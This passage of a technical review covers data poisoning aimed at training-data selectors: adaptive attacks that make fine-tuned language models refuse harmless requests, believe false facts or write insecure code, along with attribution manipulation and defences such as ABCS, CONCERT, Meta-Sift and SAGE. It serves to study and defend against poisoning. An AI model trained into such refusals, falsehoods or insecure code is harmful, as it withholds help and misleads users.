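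$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

Suppose a model's loss on a correct answer is 2.0 without the question and 1.0 with it, which gives an IFD score of 0.5. The loss on a stock refusal might fall only from 1.0 to 0.9 when a harmless question is added, because nothing in the question suggests a refusal is coming. Its score is 0.9, so IFD ranks the refusal higher.

DEITA uses trained models to grade how complex an instruction is and how good the response is, then combines the two grades. AlpaGasus asks a language model to grade how well the response answers the instruction, for example on accuracy. LESS, the influence method described earlier, ranks records against the developer's target examples.

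### Poison written for a selector

Ren and colleagues tested whether one outside supplier could exploit these scores. The supplier provided about 9–10% of a pool of otherwise clean instruction data, and the selector kept the top 15%. In the adapted attack, the supplier scored its records on its own copy of the selector before choosing which versions to submit. The researchers call this *utility-hijacking* because the supplier exploits the selector's measure of usefulness without altering the selector.

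The poisoned records contained refusals of harmless requests, false facts, or code with one of three security flaws: command injection, faulty checking of encrypted connections, and unsafe loading of stored data. The table gives the results for adapted poison. Truthfulness is the model's score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions.

| Harm | Selector | Enrichment | Effect on the fine-tuned model |
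|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | IFD | **6.07** | Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 94% |
| Refusals | LESS | 5.18 | Refusals reached 19% |
| Refusals | DEITA | 0.93 | Refusals reached 1% |
| False facts | DEITA | 3.64 | Truthfulness fell by 7.2 points |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0.20 | Truthfulness fell by 0.3 points |
| Insecure code | DEITA | **6.67** | 57% of code outputs were insecure, up from 0% |
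| Insecure code | IFD | 0 | Not trained |

Under IFD, most of the enrichment came from adapting the attack to the selector. Without adaptation, enrichment was 1.21, and the selector kept about 18% of the poisoned records, slightly more than a random draw. With adaptation, it kept about 91%, and they made up more than half of the training set. Under LESS, an existing attack not adapted to the selector had an enrichment of 1.85, compared with 5.18 for the adapted one. Enrichment was similar with a second model, Llama-3-8B (1.93 and 5.67).

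The harm depended on more than how much a selector concentrated the poison. IFD and LESS concentrated the refusal records to a similar degree, yet the model trained on IFD's selection refused almost all requests, while the one trained on LESS's selection refused about a fifth. The supplier had adapted its records to each selector separately, so the two training sets contained different poison, and the records adapted to LESS may have been less effective at causing refusals.

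### No selector resisted every kind of poison

DEITA was the safest of the three selectors against refusals but kept every insecure record, while IFD did the reverse. For false facts, DEITA and IFD both increased the poison's share about 3.6-fold in a test with a larger scoring model. AlpaGasus and LESS cut it to less than a fifth of the original, although LESS had increased the share of refusals.

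The scoring methods may explain these results, although Ren and colleagues did not test this directly. A refusal is a poor answer to a harmless question, so a quality grader gives it a low score, while IFD gives it a high score because it is hard to predict from the question. Insecure code can be complete, well formatted and apparently responsive, all of which raise its quality score. It may also be easy to predict from the instruction, in which case IFD would give it a low score. AlpaGasus may have detected some of the false facts because it uses a language model that has learned many of the true ones.

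A developer therefore cannot choose a safe selector without knowing what kind of harm to expect. To address this, Ren and colleagues' own defence, CONCERT, requires two dissimilar selectors to agree.

The evidence for insecure code is weaker than the table suggests. The pool was small, and each trained model produced only 90 outputs for the security test, of which 56, 56 and 41 were insecure in the three runs. The researchers also trained these models before narrowing the analysis to three kinds of flaw, so the enrichment figure and the measured harm do not come from exactly the same pool. These problems are too small to explain the contrast between DEITA and IFD, but they make the 57% rate of insecure outputs less certain.

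### How much of the harm comes from selection

High enrichment could coincide with harm simply because the supplier wrote potent records. Ren and colleagues checked this with two random controls, which test different things.

In the first, they drew a training set of the same size at random from the pool of refusal records adapted to LESS. Enrichment fell to 1.11, and refusals fell from 19% to 1%. The same supplier's records had almost no effect at roughly their original concentration, so the attack depended on the selector choosing them at a high rate.

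The second control, described earlier, replaced the selected false records with random ones while keeping the concentration fixed. Truthfulness fell by 5.5 points with either set, which again suggests that the drop came from the amount of poison rather than its potency, though a single run could have missed a modest difference.

The controls cannot show whether the number or the share of poisoned records matters, because both rise together when the training set's size is fixed.

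Clean data probably counteracts some kinds of poison more than others, which would explain why these results seem to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that a few hundred poisoned documents suffice however much clean data surrounds them. Clean documents almost never contain a secret trigger, so they do not teach the model to ignore it. But clean answers to harmless questions directly contradict poisoned examples of refusing them. The *PoisonForge* result also fits this explanation. Its attack needed no trigger, but the clean data contained no examples of the targeted task, so it did not teach the model to perform that task normally. None of the three studies tested this explanation.

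Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the attacks. The model that refused 94% of harmless requests scored 73.0 on general capability, compared with 73.2 for the clean one. Scores on a coding test changed by less than a point on average when the model learned to write insecure code, because that test checks whether a program works, not whether it is safe. A developer would need to test for refusals, false statements and security flaws separately.

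### Better scoring models and smaller suppliers

More capable scoring models made the attack stronger for IFD and false facts. Ren and colleagues kept the pool fixed and computed the scores with Qwen3 models of different sizes, this time keeping only the top 5% of records. Enrichment was 2.84 with 8 billion parameters, 5.12 with 14 billion and 7.04 with 32 billion. With the largest model, about 70% of the selected records were poisoned.

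IFD does not measure whether a response is true, so there is no reason to expect a better model to give false responses lower scores. A better model may find true answers easier to predict given the question, while false answers stay hard to predict. If so, selectors that grade accuracy could improve with model size even as IFD gets worse. The comparison covered one selector, one kind of poison and one pool, and involved no training.

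Even when the supplier provided only 1% of the pool, enrichment was 10.78, so its share of the training records would have been more than 10%. At 0.5%, enrichment rose to 12.81. Poison that the supplier had adapted with an 8-billion-parameter model also worked when tested on a 32-billion-parameter model, with an enrichment of 7.07. An inexact copy of the scoring model can therefore be good enough, unlike in the ALA image experiments, perhaps because different language models predict the same text poorly.

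Ren and colleagues did not test a fully private selector, or a supplier who learns only months later which records the developer accepted.

### Quality filters and poison not written for them

Most harmful data that reaches a filter was probably not written with that filter in mind. To measure what happens to such data, Li and colleagues mixed 100 harmful records with 1,900 clean ones from Dolly, a public set of human-written instructions and answers, and removed the records that DataMan rated lowest.

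They used two main types of harmful record. The openly harmful ones paired a dangerous request with a helpful answer. The benign-looking ones were ordinary Dolly records that earlier researchers had identified as weakening a model's safety training. An attacker could gather such records without writing anything. The table shows the survival rate of each type and the enrichment it implies.

| Data removed | Openly harmful: survival | Enrichment | Benign-looking: survival | Enrichment |
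|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 95% | 1.06 |
| 30% | 6% | 0.09 | 88% | 1.26 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.12 | 88% | 1.76 |
| 70% | 6% | 0.20 | 88% | 2.93 |
| 90% | 0% | 0 | 32% | **3.20** |

The filter worked well against openly harmful records, removing 70 of the 100 when it discarded only a tenth of the data. It removed few of the benign-looking ones until it discarded most of the pool. At the strictest setting, it removed about two thirds of them but an even larger share of the clean records, so the benign-looking records rose from 5% of the data to about 16%. They survived because DataMan rated them as better written than the average Dolly record, although nobody had adapted them to DataMan.

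The result was similar for a second set of benign-looking records, 39% of which survived the strictest filter. With another model, Qwen2-7B, only 12% of that set survived, so its enrichment was close to 1.

The effect on safety was smaller than one might expect from the survival rates. Li and colleagues gave each fine-tuned model 330 harmful prompts, and a language model rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 1.13 before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unfiltered clean data raised this to 2.25, since even ordinary fine-tuning can erode safety training. Adding the openly harmful records raised it to 4.42. When the filter first removed 30% of this mixed data, the score was 2.50, close to the 2.28 for clean data filtered the same way.

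With the benign-looking records, the unfiltered score was 2.35, barely above the clean baseline. At the strictest filtering level, it was 1.89, compared with 1.65 for clean data. The other two models showed gaps of 0.21 and 0.02. Scores varied by more than these gaps between neighbouring filtering levels, so the gaps are weak evidence of harm. When Llama-2 trained on the 100 benign-looking records alone, it scored 3.08, which suggests that the clean data in the mixture diluted their effect.

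Content moderation would not have caught the benign-looking records either. Llama Guard, a model that checks text for unsafe content, flagged none of them, though it flagged 87 of the 100 openly harmful records.

Filtering can also concentrate openly harmful data. Li and colleagues tried several other filters on two more datasets, and one of them, Superfiltering, raised the harmful share of one dataset because it removed clean records faster than harmful ones. Superfiltering uses a small model to compute a difficulty score like IFD, so this result agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that selecting by difficulty can favour poison. Li and colleagues also tested poison adapted to quality scores, and more than 90% of it survived when the filter removed 90% of the data.

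### Other filters

Developers might instead use anomaly detectors to look for poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned contributions to a fine-tuning dataset. The judge rated each record on whether it fitted the task, answered the request, and respected safety and privacy. Most configurations detected no poisoned records. The best detector missed most of them and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean that it caught every poisoned record and raised no false alarms. The poisoned records resembled ordinary records on the subject and contained nothing harmful in themselves.

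Perplexity filters can favor poisoned samples over clean ones. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports an average perplexity of 7.8 for poisoned responses and 14.1 for clean ones. A language model had generated the poisoned responses, which made them easy for another language model to predict. A filter that discards high-perplexity text would tend to keep them, although the averages do not show what fraction would pass a particular cutoff.

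Filters for pretraining data can also miss poisoned samples. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected the output of Poison Fountain, a public web service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to programs gathering training data. Three annotators checked 164 of its code samples and found errors in 66.5%, mostly broken logic or misuse of real programming interfaces. The filters used for StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of real files from GitHub. In a mixed pool, these filters would have left the share of faulty code almost unchanged.

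The filters check features such as file structure and formatting, which the faulty code shares with real code. Text from another kind of tool, which traps web crawlers in endless generated pages, was easier to remove, and only 16.4% of it survived. But a trivial change to its punctuation raised the survival rate to 91.9%, so the filters had been detecting a superficial feature of the text rather than its lack of meaning.

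Using a language model to look for errors may not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the annotators' criteria, and the models' chance-corrected agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. Agreement among the annotators was 0.92. A stronger model might do better, since current models differ widely in their ability to check code, but it would also have to check every document in a very large pool.

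### Inflating a sample's measured value

Researchers have proposed using influence scores to price data as well as to select it. Suppliers would then have a financial reason to raise their scores, even if they didn't want to change the model's behaviour. The tactics for raising scores matter for selection too, because a sample made to look influential might also get past a selector that ranks samples by influence.

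*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who periodically retrains a model, identifies the 100 most influential training samples for each test example, and pays their suppliers. In most of the image experiments, one dishonest supplier contributed 100 of the 11,000 training images, could make only small changes to them, and left their labels unchanged.

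The experiments covered two levels of supplier knowledge. A supplier who knew the type of data and the training method, and so could practise on stand-in models, raised its share of the payments to between 2.1 and 4.6 times the original. A supplier who could only query the previous version of the model raised its share to between 1.9 and 6.4 times the original. In the most successful case, 100 images of handwritten digits earned 6.3% of the payments instead of 1.0%. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

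The second attack works because many influence methods give high scores to outliers. An unusual sample that the model predicts badly produces a large gradient, which tends to mean a large influence. The attack also worked on a small text model trained on Shakespeare, where the supplier's share rose from 0.35% to 0.92%. That model is tiny by current standards, but Ren and colleagues' results with LESS show that suppliers can exploit gradient-based selection for much larger models.

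Whoever calculates the scores can also manipulate them. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) altered the training of the model that produced the scores, without changing the data. They tried to make a chosen sample the most influential one in the dataset. On three image datasets, this worked for 64% to 88% of the samples they tried with at most a three-point loss of accuracy, and for up to 94% with a larger loss. They also proved that some samples cannot be made the most influential, whatever the model.

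The classifiers were simple linear models built on fixed image features, and the attacker controlled their training, which an outside supplier does not. The result is more relevant to a developer who pays another company to score data. That company could favour certain suppliers while handing over a model that looks normal on accuracy tests.

Some valuation methods are open to much simpler manipulation. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) points out that several methods that use no separate validation data reward a supplier for submitting the same samples twice. Some of them also ignore the labels, so they cannot penalise wrong ones. Scoring against validation data that suppliers cannot see makes the score harder to manipulate, but hiding the data is not always enough. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) describes how to attack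 another measure of a sample's value without knowing the data distribution.

Suppliers can also disguise who submitted the data. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit, averages what each supplier adds to every possible combination of the others. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) explains that a supplier who splits a dataset across several accounts can receive more total credit than one who submits it under a single name. Splitting the dataset also makes it harder to notice that a selector is choosing one supplier's records unusually often.

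## Experiments that use selection to remove poison

A selector can also serve as a defence if its score separates poisoned samples from clean ones. Quality and difficulty scores help remove some kinds of poison but lead the selector to keep others. Researchers have therefore tried other signals, including how fast a model learns a sample, whether two dissimilar selectors agree on it, who supplied it, and how closely it resembles a few examples that someone has checked.

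### What content filters and inspectors miss

Most pipelines filter data by its content. Li and colleagues note that many published pipelines for language models combine a quality score with a check for harmful text. Well-written samples whose harm does not show in the text can pass both.

Zhang and colleagues tested three published poisoning attacks against data-selection filters. One hides a rare trigger word in product reviews, one targets code completion, and one targets a safety-trained language model. They ran each poisoned dataset and its clean counterpart through the same filters and compared the share of each that survived. The shares never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some pipelines more of the poisoned version survived. A perplexity filter caught some of the poisoned reviews because of their rare trigger word, but published pipelines leave that filter out.

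The learned quality classifier behind DCLM-baseline, a public pretraining dataset, scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's faulty text above its cutoff, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. If faulty text were rare in the pool, filtering with this classifier would increase its share of the data almost fourfold.

Some poison survived all 11 data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tested, and its effect varied with its share of the data rather than with the number of poisoned samples.

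Human inspection does not reliably find poison either. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) asked 48 professional annotators to look for poison in CIFAR-10. Each annotator saw 1,000 labelled images, 100 of them poisoned. When the attack had changed labels, the annotators missed about a tenth of the poison. When it had changed only the images, they missed more than 86%, compared with the roughly 90% they would have missed by flagging a tenth of the images at random. They also flagged 9% of the clean images. Unlike the crowd workers who labelled altered images in the Double-Cross test, these annotators knew to look for tampering. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so people might do better with larger ones.

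### Keeping the samples a model finds hard

Zhao and Wressnegger select samples by the model's behaviour during training instead of by the samples' content. A network usually learns a backdoor faster than its main task, probably because the trigger looks much the same in every poisoned sample and is paired with one label, while the clean samples of a class vary. The network's confidence soon becomes high on the poisoned samples but stays low on many clean ones. A coreset of low-confidence samples should therefore exclude most of the poisoned ones.

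Earlier defences tried to split a dataset exactly into clean and poisoned parts. A coreset needs only enough clean samples to train an accurate model, so the selector can discard anything doubtful. The method, called anti-backdoor coreset selection (ABCS), has five steps:

1. Train a model on the whole poisoned dataset for 10 epochs as a warm-up, and use its predictions to set the size of the coreset.
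2. Train it on the whole dataset for one more epoch.
3. Make the model partly unlearn the samples about which it is most uncertain.
4. Measure the entropy of its prediction on every sample and add this to the sample's running score. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 40 epochs.
5. Keep the samples with the highest scores, discard the model, and train a new one from scratch on the coreset.

The score is the *cumulative entropy*,

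$$\text{CENT}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{H_t(x) - H_t^{\min}}{H_t^{\max} - H_t^{\min}}$$

where $H_t(x)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction on sample $x$ in epoch $t$, and $H_t^{\min}$ and $H_t^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values in the dataset in that epoch. The rescaling gives each epoch equal weight. Without it, the early epochs, when entropy is high everywhere, would dominate the total.

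Suppose the marketplace's data contains a photograph of banned goods with the attacker's logo and the label "allowed", and a clean photograph of an unusual folding knife. Over four epochs, the rescaled entropy is 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for the banned goods and 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 for the knife. Their scores are 0.25 and 0.50, so the selector ranks the knife photograph higher. The selector could not distinguish the two photographs using the fourth epoch alone, because both values are 0.1.

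The warm-up sets the size of the coreset by averaging the entropy of the samples the model classifies correctly and counting how many samples exceed that average. This gave a coreset of about 54% of CIFAR-10, 33% of the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB and 82% of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and is much harder to learn. Including the misclassified samples in the average would raise the threshold, and on Tiny ImageNet this cut the coreset to 49% of the dataset and accuracy from 61.1% to 38.5%. In their slides for the ICML 2026 conference, Zhao and Wressnegger also list a simpler mode in which the developer fixes the size in advance.

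The unlearning step widens the entropy gap between clean and poisoned samples. It trains the model towards softer targets on the samples with above-average entropy. With ten classes and the default setting, the target is 0.19 for the labelled class and 0.09 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0. A penalty keeps the model's parameters close to their previous values. The model becomes even less certain about these samples, most of which are clean, while its confidence in poisoned samples should change little. This matters most for faint triggers that a network learns slowly. In tests with WaNet, an attack that slightly warps each image, cumulative entropy alone left some poison in the coreset, and the warm-up and the unlearning step each reduced it.

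### Why a single epoch or broad coverage fails

Ordinary coreset selectors remove some poison. When Zhao and Wressnegger applied entropy, margin and least confidence to CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, the coresets usually contained a smaller share of poison than the full dataset. But the result depended heavily on the epoch in which they took the scores. Some epochs gave a nearly clean coreset, but more often many poisoned samples remained. The problem grew towards the end of training, when the model had become confident about most clean samples too.

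Adding up scores over many epochs smooths out these swings, but cumulative least confidence still left a lot of poison. EL2N, which measures the error on the given label, is also accumulated over epochs. It held the attack success rate to between 2% and 6% against the Blend attack, which overlays a faint picture on each image, but it failed against WaNet.

The greedy coreset method, which is coverage-based, selects samples from every region of the data. Poisoned samples often occupy their own region in the network's features, and when they do, the method will include some of them. In the tests, it did not reliably exclude the poison, and the backdoor often survived. Pandia and colleagues linked good coverage to higher accuracy on clean data, so a developer may have to give up some of that accuracy for safety.

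### Poison left in the coreset

Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with each of eight backdoor attacks. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 95% of the time. The table shows results for six of the attacks, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Poison in coreset | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, ABCS | Attack success, ABCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small coloured square) | 0.00% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 1.0% |
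| Blend (faint overlaid picture) | 0.00% | 94.5% | 94.6% | 0.8% |
| CLB (clean-label) | 0.00% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 0.9% |
| WaNet (warped image) | 0.20% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 0.9% |
| Low Frequency (smooth pattern) | 0.19% | 94.7% | 94.1% | 3.0% |
| Adaptive-Blend (parts of a picture) | 0.54% | 94.0% | 94.4% | 5.7% |

In the worst case, enrichment was only about 0.11, and about 150 of the 2,500 poisoned images remained. Harvey, by the same researchers, was the best of the earlier defences compared. It reduced attack success to an average of 15.3%, but the Adaptive-Blend attack still succeeded against it 75.4% of the time.

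A defence also has to run quickly and preserve accuracy when the data contains no poison. On unpoisoned data, ABCS changed accuracy from 94.6% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.2% to 61.2% on Tiny ImageNet. Including the final training run, ABCS took 0.97 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, 0.75 times on GTSRB and 1.25 times on Tiny ImageNet. These times probably differ because a smaller coreset makes the final run shorter. One competing defence took between 12 and 39 times as long as ordinary training.

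All three image datasets are fairly tidy, which may make the method look better than it would on messier data. A selector that keeps samples with persistently high entropy would also keep the collective outliers that made up a quarter or more of the visual question-answering data. On such data, ABCS might remove the backdoor but leave a coreset full of samples from which the model learns little. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested the method on short film reviews with BERT-family language models, where accuracy fell slightly on the harder of two tasks. In a comparison on the easier task, an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger still succeeded 12.7% of the time.

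Rare poison can also be harder to filter out. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the network learned the backdoor more slowly, which slightly raised the risk of selecting poisoned samples, though attack success stayed below 5%. These tests did not go below 1%, but Zeng and colleagues cite a clean-label attack that worked on Tiny ImageNet at 0.05%.

### Poison made hard to learn

An attacker who knows about ABCS can try to make the poison look difficult. Zhao and Wressnegger simulated several such attackers. One added the trigger only to images that already had high cumulative entropy. Adaptive-Blend then succeeded 11.7% of the time, about twice as often as before, and the other attacks stayed below 9%. Another attacker gave each poisoned image one of four different triggers at random, and none of them succeeded more than about 2% of the time after the defence.

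The attacker's most effective approach was to give some of the poisoned samples random labels. The trigger then no longer predicts a single label, so the model takes longer to become confident about it. When half the poisoned samples had random labels, the seven attacks succeeded 9% to 30% of the time despite the defence. Inconsistent labels also weaken the backdoor, so even without any defence the same attacks succeeded only 33% to 79% of the time.

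### When uncertainty attracts poison and when it excludes it

ABCS keeps high-entropy samples and ends up with almost no poison. In the ALA attack on CIFAR-10, entropy sampling also kept high-entropy samples, but the tenth of the pool it selected contained 89% of the optimised poison. The difference is probably due to the state of the model that scores the samples, though this is an inference from the two designs that neither group of researchers tested.

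In ABCS, the scoring model has trained on every poisoned sample, with its label, for at least 10 epochs. It has learned that the trigger predicts the attacker's label, so its predictions are confident whenever the trigger appears. An active learner, however, scores samples before it has their labels. In the ALA experiments, the model had not trained on any images with the trigger when it scored the first batch, and the attacker had adjusted the images to make that model uncertain.

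The ALA results from later rounds fit this account. Entropy sampling picked almost no optimised poison after the first round. Zhi and colleagues report that it picked 23.8% of the basic poison in the first round and another 5.3% afterwards. That is about 7% of what remained, compared with about 9% for random choice. Once the model had trained on some of the poison, the selector no longer favoured the rest. Part of the drop occurred because the model had been less uncertain about the remaining images to begin with.

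Training on poisoned samples does not make a classifier confident about them unless the trigger consistently predicts the label. Müller and Böttinger's classifier stayed uncertain about its poisoned samples after training on them because their labels conflicted. The random labels in the adaptive attack on ABCS had a similar but milder effect. In the Blend attack, poisoned samples often had higher entropy than clean ones during the first 30 epochs once some of their labels were random.

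The clean-label row in the table rules out one competing explanation, that ABCS works only because dirty labels reveal the poison. A more direct test would keep the attack fixed and score the same poisoned pool before and after the scoring model trains on part of the poison.

If the explanation is right, ABCS cannot protect the choice of which samples to label, but a developer could apply it to the labelled set afterwards. In the ALA experiment on CIFAR-10, the roughly 1,000 labelled images would have contained about 45 poisoned ones, or 4.5%, which is close to the poisoning rate at which ABCS worked well. But ABCS would also discard perhaps half of the labels, which defeats much of the purpose of active learning, and it has been shown to work only on sets much larger than 1,000 images.

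### Checking who supplied the selected records

ABCS works only if the model learns the attack quickly. Ren and colleagues experimented with poisoned records that had no trigger, so they based their defence, CONCERT, on different signals. It consists of a check on suppliers and a new selection rule.

The check asks whether the selector has picked one supplier's records more often than chance would allow. Suppose a supplier provides $n$ of the $N$ records in the pool, and $X$ of them are among the $k$ that the selector keeps. If the supplier's records were no better or worse than average, the probability of seeing $X$ or more would be

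$$p = \sum_{x \geq X} \frac{\binom{n}{x}\binom{N-n}{k-x}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

For example, a supplier with 100 records in a pool of 10,000 can expect a selector that keeps 15% to take about 15 of them. The probability of 25 or more is about 0.6%, and of 30 or more about 0.01%. A developer who checks many suppliers will find some low probabilities by chance, so the test needs a correction. Ren and colleagues use two, of which Holm is the stricter. With 20 suppliers, Holm requires the lowest probability to be under 0.05/20, or 0.25%, so it would flag a supplier with 30 selected records but not one with 25.

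To measure false alarms, they reassigned the records to suppliers at random 1,000 times. The Holm version flagged at least one supplier in 2.9% to 5.1% of cases. A supplier of unusually good data also gets selected unusually often, so a flag does not prove malice, and the developer still has to look at the records.

An attacker can weaken the test by spreading the poison over several suppliers, particularly if each one also submits ordinary records that bring its acceptance rate towards the average. With poison from six suppliers, the Holm version detected only 28.5% of cases for false facts and 17% for insecure code. With the more permissive Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the test detected 48% and 34%. The test also needs accurate provenance, which an attacker with false accounts can corrupt.

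### Requiring two selectors to agree

CONCERT's second part does not depend on knowing the suppliers. It starts from the finding that no single selector resisted every kind of poison, and takes these steps:

1. Rank all the records with the selector already in use.
2. Rank them again with other available selectors, and choose as a partner the one whose ranking correlates least with the first.
3. Give each record the worse of its two ranks.
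4. Keep the records with the best scores until the selection budget runs out.

The table shows six example coding records, two of which the developer wants. The first selector grades quality and the second grades difficulty.

| Record | Quality rank | Difficulty rank | Worse rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure script A | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Insecure script B | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Sorting function | 3 | 2 | **3** |
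| Date parser | 4 | 1 | **4** |
| Chart code | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Greeting message | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The quality selector alone would keep both insecure scripts. The combined rule excludes any record with even one bad rank, so the developer gets the sorting function and the date parser.

Ren and colleagues prove that, under this rule, both selectors rank every selected record at $t^*$ or better, where $t^*$ is the worst score among the selected records. In the example, $t^*$ is 4, so no record that either selector ranks fifth or sixth can enter the training set, however the supplier wrote it. The guarantee requires no labelled poison, but it does not limit how many poisoned records rank well with both selectors. If the difficulty selector had ranked script A third and moved the other records down to make room, the script would have tied for the best score and entered the training set.

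Using the worse of the two ranks is stricter than averaging them. In the insecure-code test, averaging let in 7 poisoned records among 223, while the worse-rank rule let in none.

### How well CONCERT worked

Ren and colleagues tested the rule on two attacks that had succeeded against DEITA, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the victim.

| Measure | False facts | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment with DEITA alone | 3.59 | 6.67 |
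| Enrichment with CONCERT | 0.67 | 0 |
| DEITA's best clean records kept by CONCERT | 96.2% | 89.5% |
| The same, with the partner selector alone | 51.4% | 60.1% |

For insecure code, the fine-tuned model produced no insecure outputs in any of three runs of 90, and its score on a general coding test barely changed. For false facts, the harm to truthfulness fell by 75% in a single run. An enrichment of 0.67 only reduces the poison from 9% of the pool to about 6% of the training set.

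The last two rows show that the partner, AlpaGasus, excludes false facts well by itself but misses about half of the good records that DEITA would have found. A developer would therefore not simply switch to it, and CONCERT uses it mainly to veto records.

The choice of partner matters a great deal, and Ren and colleagues report that an arbitrary pair of selectors is not automatically safe. DEITA and IFD each enriched the false facts about 3.6-fold, so requiring those two to agree might have removed little. The correlation rule chose AlpaGasus instead, without using information about poison. But two selectors with low correlation across the whole pool may still agree on the poisoned records, which are a small part of it. The test on insecure code could not check this rule because IFD was the only candidate partner.

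Another experiment tested an attacker who knows both selectors and the rule for combining them. The attacker produced up to 32 versions of each record and submitted the one that CONCERT would rank highest. CONCERT selected no insecure code. In a pool with weaker poison, enrichment of false facts rose from 0.44 to 0.56, compared with 1.64 for DEITA alone. This attacker could only choose among versions from an unchanged generator. An attacker who trained a generator to score highly with both selectors might do better, but that remains untested.

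The extra computation is small compared with fine-tuning. For a pool of 5,500 records, DEITA took 0.07 hours on one H100 GPU and AlpaGasus took 0.97 hours. Each candidate partner tried needs its own scoring run.

### Finding a clean subset without verified examples

Many other defences need a set of samples that the developer knows to be clean, for instance to learn what normal data looks like or to retrain a backdoored model. Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of a little poison in this set. One detector found 99.95% of poisoned images when it had 100 clean reference images, and 3.1% when one of the 100 was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors from trained models reduced attack success to 12.6% with 1,000 clean images, but only to 81.8% when eight of them were poisoned. Given how much poison human inspectors miss, a developer who picks such a set by eye could easily end up with a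 useless one.

Their own method, Meta-Sift, tries to extract a small clean set from the poisoned data itself. Its premise is that a model trained only on clean samples predicts poisoned ones badly, because it has not learned the pattern behind them. The method therefore looks for a way to divide the dataset $D$ into a part $B$ for training and a remainder for testing, such that the model does as badly as possible on the remainder:

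$$\max_{B} \sum_{z \in D \setminus B} L(\theta_B, z) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_B = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta_B$ the parameters of a model trained on $B$. The part $B$ must contain at least half of the data, on the assumption that most samples are clean.

Trying every possible division is infeasible, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong in $B$. A small network computes this weight from the sample's loss. Training starts with all weights near 1 and stops early, so most samples stay in $B$. The method repeats this several times with different random seeds, averages the weights for slightly altered copies of each sample, and keeps the samples with the highest averages in each class.

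Meta-Sift treats high loss as a sign of poison, while ABCS treats low entropy as one. These approaches are consistent if the difference comes from what the scoring model was trained on, which gives some further support to the explanation of the active learning results. However, loss and entropy measure different things, since only loss depends on the label.

Zeng and colleagues report selecting subsets with no poisoned samples under a wide range of attacks, and existing defences worked about as well with these subsets as with randomly chosen clean samples. Five older detection methods that need no verified data did not match this result, and each did worse than random selection against at least one attack. The achievement is limited, however, because a defence often needs a reference set of less than 1% of the data, and finding 1,000 clean images among 50,000 is much easier than finding every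 poisoned one.

### Learning from a few verified examples

The method in *SAGE* is designed to find all the poison, but the developer must provide a few samples that an expert has confirmed as clean and a few confirmed as poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the default is 20 clean images (two from each of the ten classes) and two poisoned ones.

That is too few to train a classifier, so SAGE compares samples by similarity. It first trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to give similar features to images of the same class. It then scores each image $x$ in the suspect data against the set $G$ of verified examples:

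$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_j} g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_j}}$$

where $s_j$ is the similarity between the features of $x$ and those of verified example $j$, $g_j$ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest examples count. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. Suppose $\tau$ is 13. An image equally similar to all 22 examples scores 2/22, or 0.09. If its similarity is 0.9 to the two poisoned examples and 0.6 to the clean ones, each poisoned example counts about 49 times as much, and the score rises to 0.83.

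*SAGE* includes a direct comparison with Meta-Sift. The attacks replaced 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 with poisoned versions to make the model misclassify one chosen image without a trigger. The table gives results for alterations of medium strength.

| Attack | Success, no defence | SAGE: poison removed | SAGE: attack success | Meta-Sift: poison removed | Meta-Sift: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
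| Feature Collision | 25% | 497 of 500 | 0% | 42 of 500 | 25% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 496 of 500 | 0% | 84 of 500 | 35% |
| Gradient Matching | 95% | 480 of 500 | 5% | 51 of 500 | 40% |

SAGE removed between 769 and 897 images in these tests, under 2% of the dataset, and between 35% and 46% of the removed images were clean. EPIC, a defence that uses no verified data, limited Gradient Matching to the same 5% attack success as SAGE but discarded about 20,000 images.

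The comparison puts Meta-Sift at a disadvantage because the method is designed to find the cleanest samples, but the experiment used it to remove poisoned ones by discarding the 1,000 lowest-ranked samples. These included more poisoned images than the roughly 10 expected in a random 1,000, but far too few for the method to work as a filter. The table does not show whether the top-ranked samples were clean.

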